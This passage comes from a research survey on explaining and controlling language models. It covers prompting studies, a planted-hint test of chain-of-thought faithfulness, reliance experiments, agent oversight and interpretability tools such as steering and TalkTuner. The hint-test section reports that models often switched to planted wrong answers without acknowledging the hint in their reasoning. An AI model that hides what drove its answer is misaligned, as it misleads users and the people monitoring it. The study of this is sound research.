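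In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, a 2023 CHI paper, Qian Yang of Cornell University and others followed ten people who tried to build a tutorial chatbot by giving written instructions to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs and three had little or no programming experience. Participants tried prompts as ideas occurred to them but struggled to make systematic progress, Yang explained in *Community Perspective*, an interview for AI2050, the fellowship that partly funded the work. They instructed the model as they would a person. Repeating an instruction made GPT-3 more likely to follow it, but people were reluctant to do so even after the researchers told them it helped, because it felt impolite.

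Yang was most worried about brittle prompts, which work for some inputs and fail for others. Someone who gets plausible answers to three questions may conclude that the chatbot is ready, although such a small test is very little evidence of how it will handle the next thousand. Most people who write prompts haven't been trained to test for this, as programmers are.

Repairing a prompt also requires noticing that the output is wrong. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) asked 120 beginning coders to describe a program in words, judge whether the generated code was correct, and edit the description if the code was wrong. Novices can have trouble with each step, and those who cannot read the code well have little information to help them edit the prompt. Models have improved greatly since these studies, but *How to Ask the AI*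 (2026) still describes prompting as a skill that can challenge experienced users.

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared prompting directly with older ways of teaching a classifier. They asked 37 people who were not programmers to imagine that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral. Each person marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove", which gave the researchers a personal standard to test against. On average, people wanted to remove 35. Each person then built a filter in three ways, with 15 minutes for each:

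- **Labelling:** marking comments as examples, with an active learning algorithm choosing which ones.
- **Rules:** writing lists of words and phrases to block.
- **Prompting:** describing the unwanted comments to a language model.

Prompted filters had the highest F1 scores, 0.141 above labelling and 0.105 above rules. The gain came from recall, the share of unwanted comments a filter catches, which was 0.205 higher than with labelling. For someone with 35 unwanted comments, that means catching about seven more. But accuracy was nearly the same for all three methods, so the prompted filters must also have removed about seven more comments that the person wanted to keep. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake the user minds more.

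Prompting was also the fastest way to start. People writing prompts reached, on average, 95 per cent of their best F1 score within five minutes, but then made little progress. Labelling and rules started with lower scores and were still improving when time ran out. When a prompted filter made mistakes, people tended to add another category of unwanted comment, because making an existing instruction more precise took more thought. Some pasted misclassified comments into the prompt as examples, much as they would when labelling, and others wrote prompts that looked like rules.

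No method suited everyone. People who knew what they disliked only when they saw it found labelling easiest, and rated it less frustrating and less mentally demanding than the other methods. Those with a clear, general preference found prompting easiest. One said that a rule might need a thousand words, whereas a prompt to the language model could need only ten. The experiment may understate how well labelling can work, since 15 minutes is a short time to collect examples. Today's stronger models would probably follow prompts better, but they still could not apply a preference that the user could not put into words.

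Designers have started to put visible controls back. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compared a design called Malleable Prompting with ordinary written prompts to test whether it gave people better control and made the effects of changing a preference easier to inspect. Its 12 participants used language models every day and rated their own prompting skill at 5.2 out of 7, so the study is more about practised users than novices like Yang's.

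All of this gives users control over how a finished model responds to a request. Ziems and colleagues point out that most users have little influence over the design of the model itself. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, gives them more influence but takes much more work than writing a prompt.

### Asking the model why

In 2023, researchers testing an early version of GPT-4 asked it to translate "The doctor is here" into Portuguese, which has masculine and feminine words for "doctor". It used the masculine word and, when asked why, replied that the masculine is usually the default. Asked which professions have a feminine default, it listed several, including teacher. But when the researchers asked it in a new session to translate "The teacher is here", it again used the masculine word and again explained that the default is usually masculine. Each explanation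 sounds reasonable to a user who sees only that one, but Liao and Vaughan reprint the exchange as an example of explanations that contradict each other.

MYCIN answered WHY questions by reading from a record of the rules it had tried, whereas a language model explains an output by generating more text, the same way it generated the output. Training rewards plausible text, but a plausible reason is not guaranteed to be the one that determined the output.

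Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought. This seems more trustworthy than a reason given afterwards, because the model can use the text in producing its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the process in two steps, where M is the model, x the prompt, c the written reasoning and y the answer:

c ~ M( · | x)

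y ~ M( · | x, c)

The model generates the reasoning from the prompt, then the answer from the prompt and the reasoning. Because x also appears in the second line, something in the prompt can affect the answer without passing through the reasoning. It can also affect the reasoning itself. If a prompt suggests that the answer is B, the model may argue for B without mentioning the suggestion. The answer then follows from the argument, but a reader cannot tell why the model argued for B.

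Researchers can test how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changes. Young reports that Lanham and others did this with Claude models and found that the dependence varied a lot from task to task. So a reader cannot assume either that the written reasoning determined the answer or that it had no effect.

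### The planted-hint test

To find out whether models disclose what influenced them, researchers can plant the influence themselves. Young used 498 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, from two standard tests of academic knowledge. The procedure was as follows:

1. Ask the model the question and record its answer.
2. Choose one of the three wrong options at random, and ask again with a hint pointing to it.
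3. Count the hint as an influence if the model changes its answer to the hinted option.
4. For those cases, check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is an acknowledgement rate:

rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all answers changed to the hinted option

One hint stated that a Stanford professor believed the answer was, say, C. Another told the model it had chosen C in an earlier conversation. A third was a tag in the question's data labelled as the answer key. The others described the answer an automated grader expected, or one that someone had obtained by breaking into a database. Young also tried moving the wrong answer to the first position, but this changed only 186 answers and he left it out of the main analysis.

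The five written hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those that included a hint. Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and it found that 7,161 cases, or 69.7 per cent, did. In the other 3,115, the tested model had switched to a planted wrong answer, and a person checking its reasoning would not have seen it acknowledge that the hint was the cause.

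| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by the judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The last column comes from a second method, which searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. Nearly all the reasoning mentioned that opinion, but by the judge's standard only about half relied on it. A model might write that a professor favours C and that it will work the problem out independently, then argue for C. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, although the reasoning misleads the reader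 about what mattered.

Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. QwQ and OLMo-3.1 both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent. The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and others had earlier reported 39 per cent using less explicit hints.

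People who read only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned it in 87.5 per cent of cases, but the final answer did in only 28.6 per cent. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

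One weakness of the test is that it treats every change to the hinted option as an effect of the hint, when an unsure model may change its answer anyway. Young asked 5,976 questions with the hint about an earlier answer. If 2 per cent of those answers would have moved to the hinted option by chance, that would account for about 120 of the 650 changes, and an honest explanation of those 120 would not have given the hint as the cause.

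*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any explanation leaves things out, as Miller's survey of human explanation found, and an incomplete account is different from a false one. Kulesza and colleagues had drawn much the same distinction between completeness and soundness. This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but it is less reassuring for someone who has to decide whether to trust an answer, because the explanation omits the reason the answer is wrong.

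Written reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete. Young cites Baker and others, who argued that it can still help people monitor models for dangerous behaviour, because the text only needs to be related to that behaviour. Young's results are somewhat encouraging, since models acknowledged the stolen answer key more than twice as often as an answer they had supposedly given earlier. For some structured problems, Lyu and others had a model translate the question into a program, which a computer then ran. The program is a faithful explanation because it produced the answer, but most questions people ask cannot be turned into programs. Researchers who have a model's weights can also look for hidden influences in its internal state.

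### What makes people rely on an answer

An explanation can be persuasive without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) use "explanation" to mean the supporting details a model gives with an answer, whether or not they are faithful. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions. The participants looked for sources and became suspicious when the model contradicted itself.

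The researchers then tested these features on 308 American adults. They chose 12 two-answer questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers attributed to a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer, right or wrong, came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

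| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | People's accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Even without explanations or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions whose wrong answers sounded plausible. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments with reviews and logic questions. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

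This happened even though people clicked a link only about a quarter of the time. Some treated the presence of links as a sign of credibility, which could have increased overreliance. But 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when a source contradicted it. People spent 1.39 minutes on a wrong answer when they had sources but no explanation, compared with 0.89 minutes when they had neither. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Liao and Vaughan, who regard links to search results as a kind of explanation, cite a 2023 study in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations or made statements that their sources did not support.

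Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer had neither sources nor an explanation, 65 per cent of people said they would probably ask one. With an explanation but still no sources, the figure was 28 per cent. Miller had described good explanation as a dialogue. Chatbots make dialogue easy, but people have little reason to continue it if the first reply satisfies them.

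The best design depends on how often the model is right. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would answer 72 per cent of questions correctly with explanations alone, 69 per cent with sources alone and 74 per cent with both. A company that measured only overall accuracy would therefore prefer explanations to sources, even though users given explanations would notice fewer of the model's mistakes.

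Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People relied less on these wrong answers than on those with consistent explanations or no explanation. The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may have contributed. They suggest that interfaces highlight contradictions. This could help while models still contradict themselves, but if models became more consistent without becoming more accurate, people would lose one of the few warnings they notice unaided.

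Stating uncertainty is another way to warn people, but designers have to decide what kind of uncertainty to show. A language model assigns a probability to each token, which can be low simply because there are several good ways to say the same thing. Liao, Vaughan and others tested two kinds of highlighting on 30 programmers who used a code completion tool. Highlighting the tokens that the model had been least likely to generate was of little benefit. Highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit, as predicted by a separate model trained on past edits, helped them work more efficiently, and they preferred it. A chatbot can also express doubt in words, but this is useful only if it sounds doubtful when it is more likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude from several later studies that some kinds of uncertainty information improve reliance on language models and others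 do not.

### When the model acts

A user can reject a wrong answer before acting on it. This is harder with an agent, here meaning a language model that plans a series of steps, uses tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and decides what to do next from the results. Explaining its last output may reveal little about what went wrong. To explain a purchase, in Liao and Vaughan's example, someone would need to know why the model requested that product, what else the shop had offered and at what price.

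Errors also accumulate over a long run. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake in about 67 per cent of runs (0.98²⁰). Every step after an early error can still look sensible. An agent that misreads a date may carefully compare flights for the wrong day and give good reasons for its choice.

The organisers of the sixth workshop on human-centred explainable AI, held at CHI in April 2026, chose agents as its theme because they thought existing explanation methods could not deal with them. They argued that users need to know before a run what the agent might do, what further actions that could set off and what the risks are. They said users also need to know during the run why it is taking so long.

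*Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026), a paper from the workshop, argues that people need fewer routine exchanges with an agent than with a chatbot, but more information to oversee it. It proposes explaining the agent's actions and process, its uncertainty, and its coordination, and recommends letting users choose which explanations they see and when. It also warns that users may be unsure whether an agent is the source of an action or only a channel for it. Bellotti and Edwards raised a similar problem in 2001, when they argued that systems that mediate between people should disclose who is doing what.

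Companies have to keep track of many agents at once. Another workshop paper, *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), reports a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. Of these, 80.2 per cent rated automatic safeguards that block an agent from breaking policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1 per cent said the same of records that trace an agent's logic and sources. The paper separates explanations at design time from those at run time. At design time, a company might keep an inventory of its agents, a card for each and a graph of which ones depend on which, partly so that staff can see what permissions an agent has inherited. Run-time records help people trace how one agent's action set off another's. Like the survey of physicians in MYCIN's day, this one recorded what people think they want and did not test whether having it would help them oversee agents better.

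*Responsible generation and evaluation of agentic AI* argues that people who were not present during a run need enough evidence to work out afterwards which steps the agent took, what information it relied on, which safeguards were in force and where people made decisions. The agent's own written account is not enough, because it could leave out an influence, as the reasoning in Young's test did. A log kept by the surrounding software can show that the agent opened a certain page or sent a payment, but not why.

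Users also need some control over an agent's actions, and Horvitz's rule for acting or asking suggests when an agent should stop for approval. Let q be the chance that the next step is wrong, H the harm if it goes ahead, r the chance that the person would catch the mistake and c the cost of interrupting them. Ignoring the risk that the person blocks a correct step, asking is worthwhile when

r × q × H > c

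Suppose an agent is about to buy a $600 non-refundable ticket, there is a 2 per cent chance that the purchase is a mistake, and the user would catch half of such mistakes if asked. Asking saves 0.5 × 0.02 × $600 = $6 on average, far more than the 50 cents' worth of the user's time that the interruption takes. If the user can cancel the ticket later for $5, asking saves only 5 cents on average, so the agent should go ahead without asking. Undo buttons therefore reduce the need for approval, but some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

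The chance that the user catches a wrong step, r, may be low. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people followed about half of the AI's wrong suggestions even when the design made them think first. Someone who has approved 40 correct steps in a row may well read the next request less carefully. If r falls to 0.05, the check on the expensive ticket is worth only 60 cents. If the agent shows its whole plan at the start, the user makes only one decision but has to judge steps whose details depend on what the agent finds along the way.

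The workshop papers offer arguments, survey results and a prototype, so they do not settle which of these interfaces works best. *AgentCraft IUI 2026*, a workshop at that year's ACM Intelligent User Interfaces (IUI) conference, invited research on confirmation prompts, pause and undo controls, and planning shared between user and agent. ACM IUI also announced a workshop on human oversight, whose organisers warned that poorly designed oversight could create a false sense of safety and make it unclear who is accountable. A useful experiment would plant errors in an agent's run and compare people who approve the plan, people who approve each step and people who can only undo actions. It would have to measure the harmful actions they stop, the correct ones they block and the time they spend, because an interface that requires approval for every action could stop many harmful ones but take more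 time than the agent saves.

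## Letting users see and change a model's internal representations, from 2023

Researchers can examine a language model's internal state to look for influences that its written reasoning leaves out. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can read some concepts from these activations, including the model's inferences about its user, and can change the activations while the model runs. Since about 2023, HCI researchers have been building these methods into interfaces for other people to use.

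Most of the methods come from mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out the computations inside a neural network from its internal parts.

### A field that grew up on blogs

Mechanistic interpretability grew partly out of the work on image models published in Distill. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes how it then developed on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, apart from other research on explanation. When its researchers turned to language models, specialists in language processing complained that they were rediscovering known methods, and some techniques now considered mechanistic are indeed older than the field. In 2024, the Web of Science database listed 23 publications on mechanistic interpretability and machine learning, against 960 on interpretable machine learning. The database leaves out blog posts, so anyone who searched only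 academic databases would have missed much of the field.

Mechanistic interpretability also differs from explainable AI in its aims. Methods like LIME and SHAP work with many kinds of model and give someone reasons for a particular output. Mechanistic researchers want to find the algorithm a network has learned, which Chris Olah compared to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. Their findings may hold for only one network. AI safety motivates many of these studies, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers hope to detect and control dangerous behaviour that tests of a model's outputs could miss, so they have built their tools mainly for each other.

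### Reading a concept and pushing on it

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from a model's internal state. To build one, researchers run the model on many labelled texts, such as conversations with children and with adults, and record the activations. They then train the probe to predict the label:

P(concept) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the internal state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ converts the score into a probability. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible states along which the concept becomes more probable.

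Activation steering moves the state along such a direction while the model runs:

new state = old state + strength × direction

The direction can come from a probe or from comparing two sets of prompts. For example, researchers can average the model's internal states under instructions to be flattering, do the same under instructions to be blunt, and subtract one average from the other.

In an invented example with only two activations, the state is (1, −0.5), the weights are (0.8, 0.6) and the constant is 0. The score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62. Steering along the weights with a strength of 2 moves the state to (2.6, 0.7), which raises the score to 2.5 and the probability to 0.92.

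In this example, steering also has an unintended side effect on any other concept that depends only on the second activation, moving it from −0.5 to 0.7. In the same way, a slider labelled "age" could shift the model's guess about education if the directions for age and education overlap.

A probe that predicts a concept accurately shows that the model's internal state contains information about that concept, but the model may not use that information. Steering is a better test of whether it does, because changing the representation should then change the output.

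### Splitting the state into features

Probes and steering directions require someone to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without being given a list. It is a second, smaller network, trained to rebuild the state from a few parts chosen out of a very large set:

state = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + constant + error

Each v is a direction, called a feature (in this field the word means part of the internal state, not a property of the input), and each a is how active that feature is. Training keeps two things small, the error and the total activity:

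error² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + …)

A higher λ leaves fewer features active at once, which makes the result easier to read but usually makes the rebuilt state less accurate. Researchers or another AI model then label each feature from the inputs that activate it most. A user can turn a feature up or down by changing its activation *a*.

### Moving a state from one prompt to another

Activation patching means copying a state from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets people without a research background do this by dragging and dropping.

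PatchLens displays a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. It fills the cells with a method called the logit lens. Normally only the last layer's state goes through the final step that scores every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to the earlier layers too, so each cell can show the words closest to the state at that point. The main example uses a Llama model with 70 billion parameters:

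1. The user runs "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the model predicts "Paris".
2. The user runs "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model predicts "Rome".
3. In the first grid, the user clicks on the state for "Tower" at layer 20. Its closest words include "France" in first place and "Paris" in third.
4. The user drags that cell onto "um", the last token of "Colosseum", at layer 20 of the second grid.
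5. PatchLens runs the second prompt again with the copied state in place, and the model now predicts "Paris".

The logit lens showed that information about France was present, and the patch showed that this state was enough to change the answer. The patch does not show that the model stores the location only there, or that the same layer matters for other landmarks, so researchers repeat the experiment over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts before drawing either conclusion.

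Failed patches are harder to interpret. If the answer had stayed "Rome", a researcher would look for the information elsewhere. A beginner could not easily tell whether the patch had missed the information, the prompt was badly chosen or the tool was broken.

### What a chatbot assumes about its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents TalkTuner, a system that Yida Chen and others at Harvard built for ordinary chatbot users. Its developers included Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who had earlier worked on the What-If Tool and TensorFlow Playground. Probes read the model's internal state for its inferences about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and a dashboard beside the chat displays them. The user can change an inference, and the system then steers the model's internal state towards the new setting.

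The guesses change as the conversation goes on. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre, "Hi, how are you?" might change the estimated age from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might change it to older adult.

Nineteen people used the dashboard in a study with three tasks. They appreciated seeing the chatbot's guesses about them, noticed biased answers and reported a greater sense of control. The strongest of these findings is that they noticed bias, because a user who changes only the assumed income and gets different advice learns something about the chatbot that a single reply would not show. But a greater sense of control does not show that the new advice suited people better.

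*Neural Transparency* (Karny, 2025) tested a display for people who design their own chatbots by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot follows in every conversation. The interface measured the model's internal state along directions for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, and drew the predicted personality as a chart of rings. In an online experiment, people who had the display liked it and trusted the system more than people with an ordinary chatbot interface did, but it did not change how they revised their designs.

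### Correcting a mistake with a slider

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) studied steering with eight machine learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never used it. The participants debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, the model followed words written over a picture instead of what the picture showed, for example preferring "zebra" to "banana". In the other, replacing a man with a woman in a picture moved the model's guess towards a lower-status job.

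The tool, SemanticLens, used a sparse autoencoder to split the state for each image into features. It ranked them by how much each contributed to the model's answer. Participants first worked from this ranking alone, then got a slider for each feature:

new activation = old activation × (1 + m)

The slider value m runs from −1, which removes a feature, to 1, which doubles its activation. For one picture of a doctor whom the model mistook for a nurse, a feature labelled "woman" had an activation of 3.3, so setting m to 1 raises it to 6.6.

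With the ranking alone, participants could only guess which feature had caused the mistake. With the slider, all eight tested a cause and corrected both kinds of error. They needed an average of 2.1 attempts for the written words and 1.5 for the gender bias. Six based their trust on how the model responded to their changes, whereas some had earlier trusted the explanations because they looked plausible. Seven participants mostly removed suspicious features, and only two strengthened the right ones, perhaps because the tool ranked features by their contribution to the wrong answer.

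The participants could control these predictions, but the tasks were easy because the written words and the change of gender were visible in the pictures. The second task may have gone faster because everyone had practised on the first. One participant corrected the written-words error on the fourth attempt without working out what was wrong. Only one of the eight understood what the slider did. Others thought they were adjusting the model's weights or fine-tuning it.

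Three participants worried that changing one feature would affect others, and three pointed out that correcting the model on one picture does not show that the correction will work on the next. For example, removing the feature that responds to text might improve the result for a labelled banana but worsen it for a street sign. One participant asked for an overall score showing how much each local correction worsened results elsewhere. EluciDebug's users had the same problem ten years earlier.

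Labarta and colleagues found only two earlier studies that had measured outcomes for people who used steering or read its results. In one, 12 people tried a tool for exploring a language model's concepts, mainly to test its usability. In the other, 190 people rated text that Diallo and others had steered towards one of six emotions at eight strengths. As the strength increased, readers noticed five of the six emotions more. But beyond a certain strength the text became less coherent, so a slider for a chatbot's tone would need a limit well below that.

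### Teaching people to run the experiments

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues gave 13 philosophy graduate students a programming notebook for the logit lens. One student asked how the model would complete "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several states in the middle of the network ranked "steward" highly before the last layer predicted "co", probably the beginning of "copilot". The student had found a possible stereotype but was unsure how to generalise from it. Several students wanted to change the states as well as read them, so the researchers included patching.

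They then recruited 61 people without a formal background in AI for a one-hour online study. Thirty-two used PatchLens, and 29 used Transformer Explainer, a popular tool that teaches the parts of a language model with diagrams of a small one. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
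| Own rating of understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a new prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Mental demand, median out of 10 | 7 | 8 |

The difference in correct answers was not statistically significant, though Transformer Explainer may still have a real advantage. The result rules out an advantage for PatchLens of more than about a third of a question. One question used the word "weights", which PatchLens's lessons never taught, but the gap remained when that question was excluded.

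The two groups rated their own understanding almost the same. The PatchLens group's ratings were higher than its test scores on six of the nine topics, compared with one for the Transformer Explainer group. Putting ratings and test scores on the same scale is only a rough way to measure overconfidence, but the result resembles what Kaur and colleagues saw in data scientists who were confident about charts they could not explain.

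PatchLens did get people to experiment. Many of their prompts followed patterns from the lessons with new content. One lesson used "Earlier I told you my favorite color" to show that the model has access only to what is in the prompt, and a participant tried the same pattern with a favourite kind of pet. PatchLens users wrote more about difficulty operating the interface, and one never seemed to get the dragging to work, while Transformer Explainer users wrote more about jargon and confusing material.

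ELIA, the web application with AI-written descriptions, mostly lets people look at a model's internals. In interviews, the students who tried it found the main graph of the model's features overwhelming and often relied on the person running the session for context. Eidt and Feldhus suggested that users might need richer tools for intervening in the model to fully understand its behaviour.

### A proposal for a new kind of interaction

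In November 2026, Huang, Yeh and colleagues proposed in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* that designers treat a model's internal state as something people can work with directly, like the windows and icons of a graphical interface. They call this neural representation interaction and describe any such interface by four choices:

| Dimension | Options | TalkTuner |
|---|---|---|
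| Interaction: what the user does | Inspect, steer or edit | Inspect and steer |
| Target: which part of the model | Activations, components, circuits or parameters | Activations |
| Referent: what that part stands for | A concept, a computation, information about the user or a behaviour | Information about the user |
| Purpose: what it is for | Understanding the model, making sense of a subject, supporting decisions, auditing or control | Control and auditing |

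A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. Steering usually means a gradual adjustment, while editing makes a specific change, such as removing a part.

Huang and colleagues placed 11 existing interfaces in this scheme, and most were for experts who audit models. Only three were for lay users: TalkTuner, Neural Transparency and a later version of Neural Transparency that follows a whole conversation. Of these, only TalkTuner lets people change the model's internal state. The 11 are examples rather than a complete count, and PatchLens is not among them, but they show how little designers have tried for non-specialists.

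The paper is mainly useful for identifying combinations that nobody has built. In one imagined application, a user notices that an assistant keeps recommending low-salt recipes and short walks. The interface traces this to an inferred chronic illness, shows the one remark that prompted the inference and lets the user suppress the inference to see whether the advice changes. In another, a recruiter compares two CVs that differ only in the name of a university, swaps the model's internal states for the two names and checks whether the assessment changes. The swap is needed because a model can detect something about an applicant without using it in the decision.

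The methods may not yet be reliable enough for these design ideas. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that steering directions work inconsistently on inputs unlike those used to find them, and can change unrelated behaviour. A recruiter who suppressed a direction for gender might also change how the model assessed something else, and would need to test many CVs to find out.

### Wrong labels and the choice of unit

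Lay users depend on an interface's labels because they cannot check a list of activations themselves. In the SemanticLens study, seven of the eight practitioners valued the example images for features, but four found the written descriptions confusing. In ELIA, an AI model labels each feature based on the words that activate it most, and the application's automatic checks assume those labels are correct.

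A plausible label may not even mean that the network has learned anything. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes, sparse autoencoders, feature attribution and even some causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They want researchers to compare each explanation with specific alternatives and to state how uncertain it is. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar check on saliency maps in 2018. Tools for the public would need such checks even more, because their users are less likely to think of them.

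Researchers also disagree about what to label. Anthropic (2023) argued against labelling single neurons because many respond to unrelated things, like the unit in *Feature Visualization* that responded to cats, foxes and cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate these concepts.

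In 2026 several researchers returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that they could describe a language model's behaviour about as sparsely with neurons as with the features of an autoencoder. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image model had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

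Part of the disagreement is about whether to describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it or by what it adds to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) give the example of a neuron that is active for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the name "John". An automatic description of what activates it does not mention "John", so a user who relied on that description when turning the neuron down would be surprised by the result. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

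Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models using the same limit on error. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A person cannot read 320 labels per layer for every token, so an interface has to select a few, whether it shows neurons or other units.

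Neurons have one clear advantage for control because they are part of the model, whereas an autoencoder's features come from a second network that rebuilds the model's state with some error. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Designers could therefore offer some sliders without training anything extra, although nobody has yet shown that users would understand them better.

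### Control or a feeling of control

Steering and patching change what a model produces, which gives users some control, but it is less certain whether users can get the output they want. The best evidence comes from the eight practitioners, who corrected every mistake they were given, but they were specialists working on easy cases with the right answers in front of them. Among lay users, TalkTuner increased the sense of control and helped people notice bias, while Karny's display increased trust without changing what people did. PatchLens users could change a prediction, but the study measured their knowledge of language models and did not test whether they could make one behave as they wished.

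Understanding how a chatbot works may not make people better at using it. Lincroft and colleagues cite one experiment in which a short lesson on how a model works did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and led them to ignore more of the right ones. But in another experiment they cite, a two-hour workshop improved students' ability to judge a model's answers.

A fair test of control would give lay users a goal, such as getting advice suited to a beginner, and measure how often the result met it. Some people would get a working slider, some would type what they wanted, and others would get a slider connected to nothing. If people with the dummy slider felt as much in control as those with the working one, that feeling would be weak evidence that the real slider worked. Placebic explanations similarly raised trust in the nutrition app. Typing is an important comparison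 because most users already know how to do it. A slider would be worth adding mainly where it reveals an assumption that users would not have thought to correct, or changes behaviour that a prompt does not.

Users of most commercial chatbots can steer them only if the company provides the controls, and the company can use the same methods for its own purposes. Huang and colleagues warn that companies could use information inferred about users to target advertisements. A probe that lets someone correct a chatbot's guess about their income could therefore also help the company sell them things.

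## Conferences, workshops and funders that brought the fields together

HCI and AI researchers published most of their joint work at conferences, while mechanistic interpretability developed largely on blogs. Computer scientists often publish their main results as full papers at an annual conference, whereas scientists in many other fields use conference talks to preview journal articles. A computer scientist's choice of conference therefore affects who reviews the work and who hears about it.

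The ACM Intelligent User Interfaces conference (IUI) has typical rules for submitting and presenting papers. The *Call for Papers* for its 2026 meeting set a submission deadline of 10 October 2025, with decisions due by 12 December. Authors had to remove their names before review and support their claims with suitable evidence, such as a user study or a computational analysis. At least one author of each accepted paper had to attend in person to present it.

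A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, usually lasting half a day or a full day. Its organisers pick a topic, invite short papers and review them lightly, so people can present unfinished work or an argument without an experiment to support it.

### How a workshop can start a field

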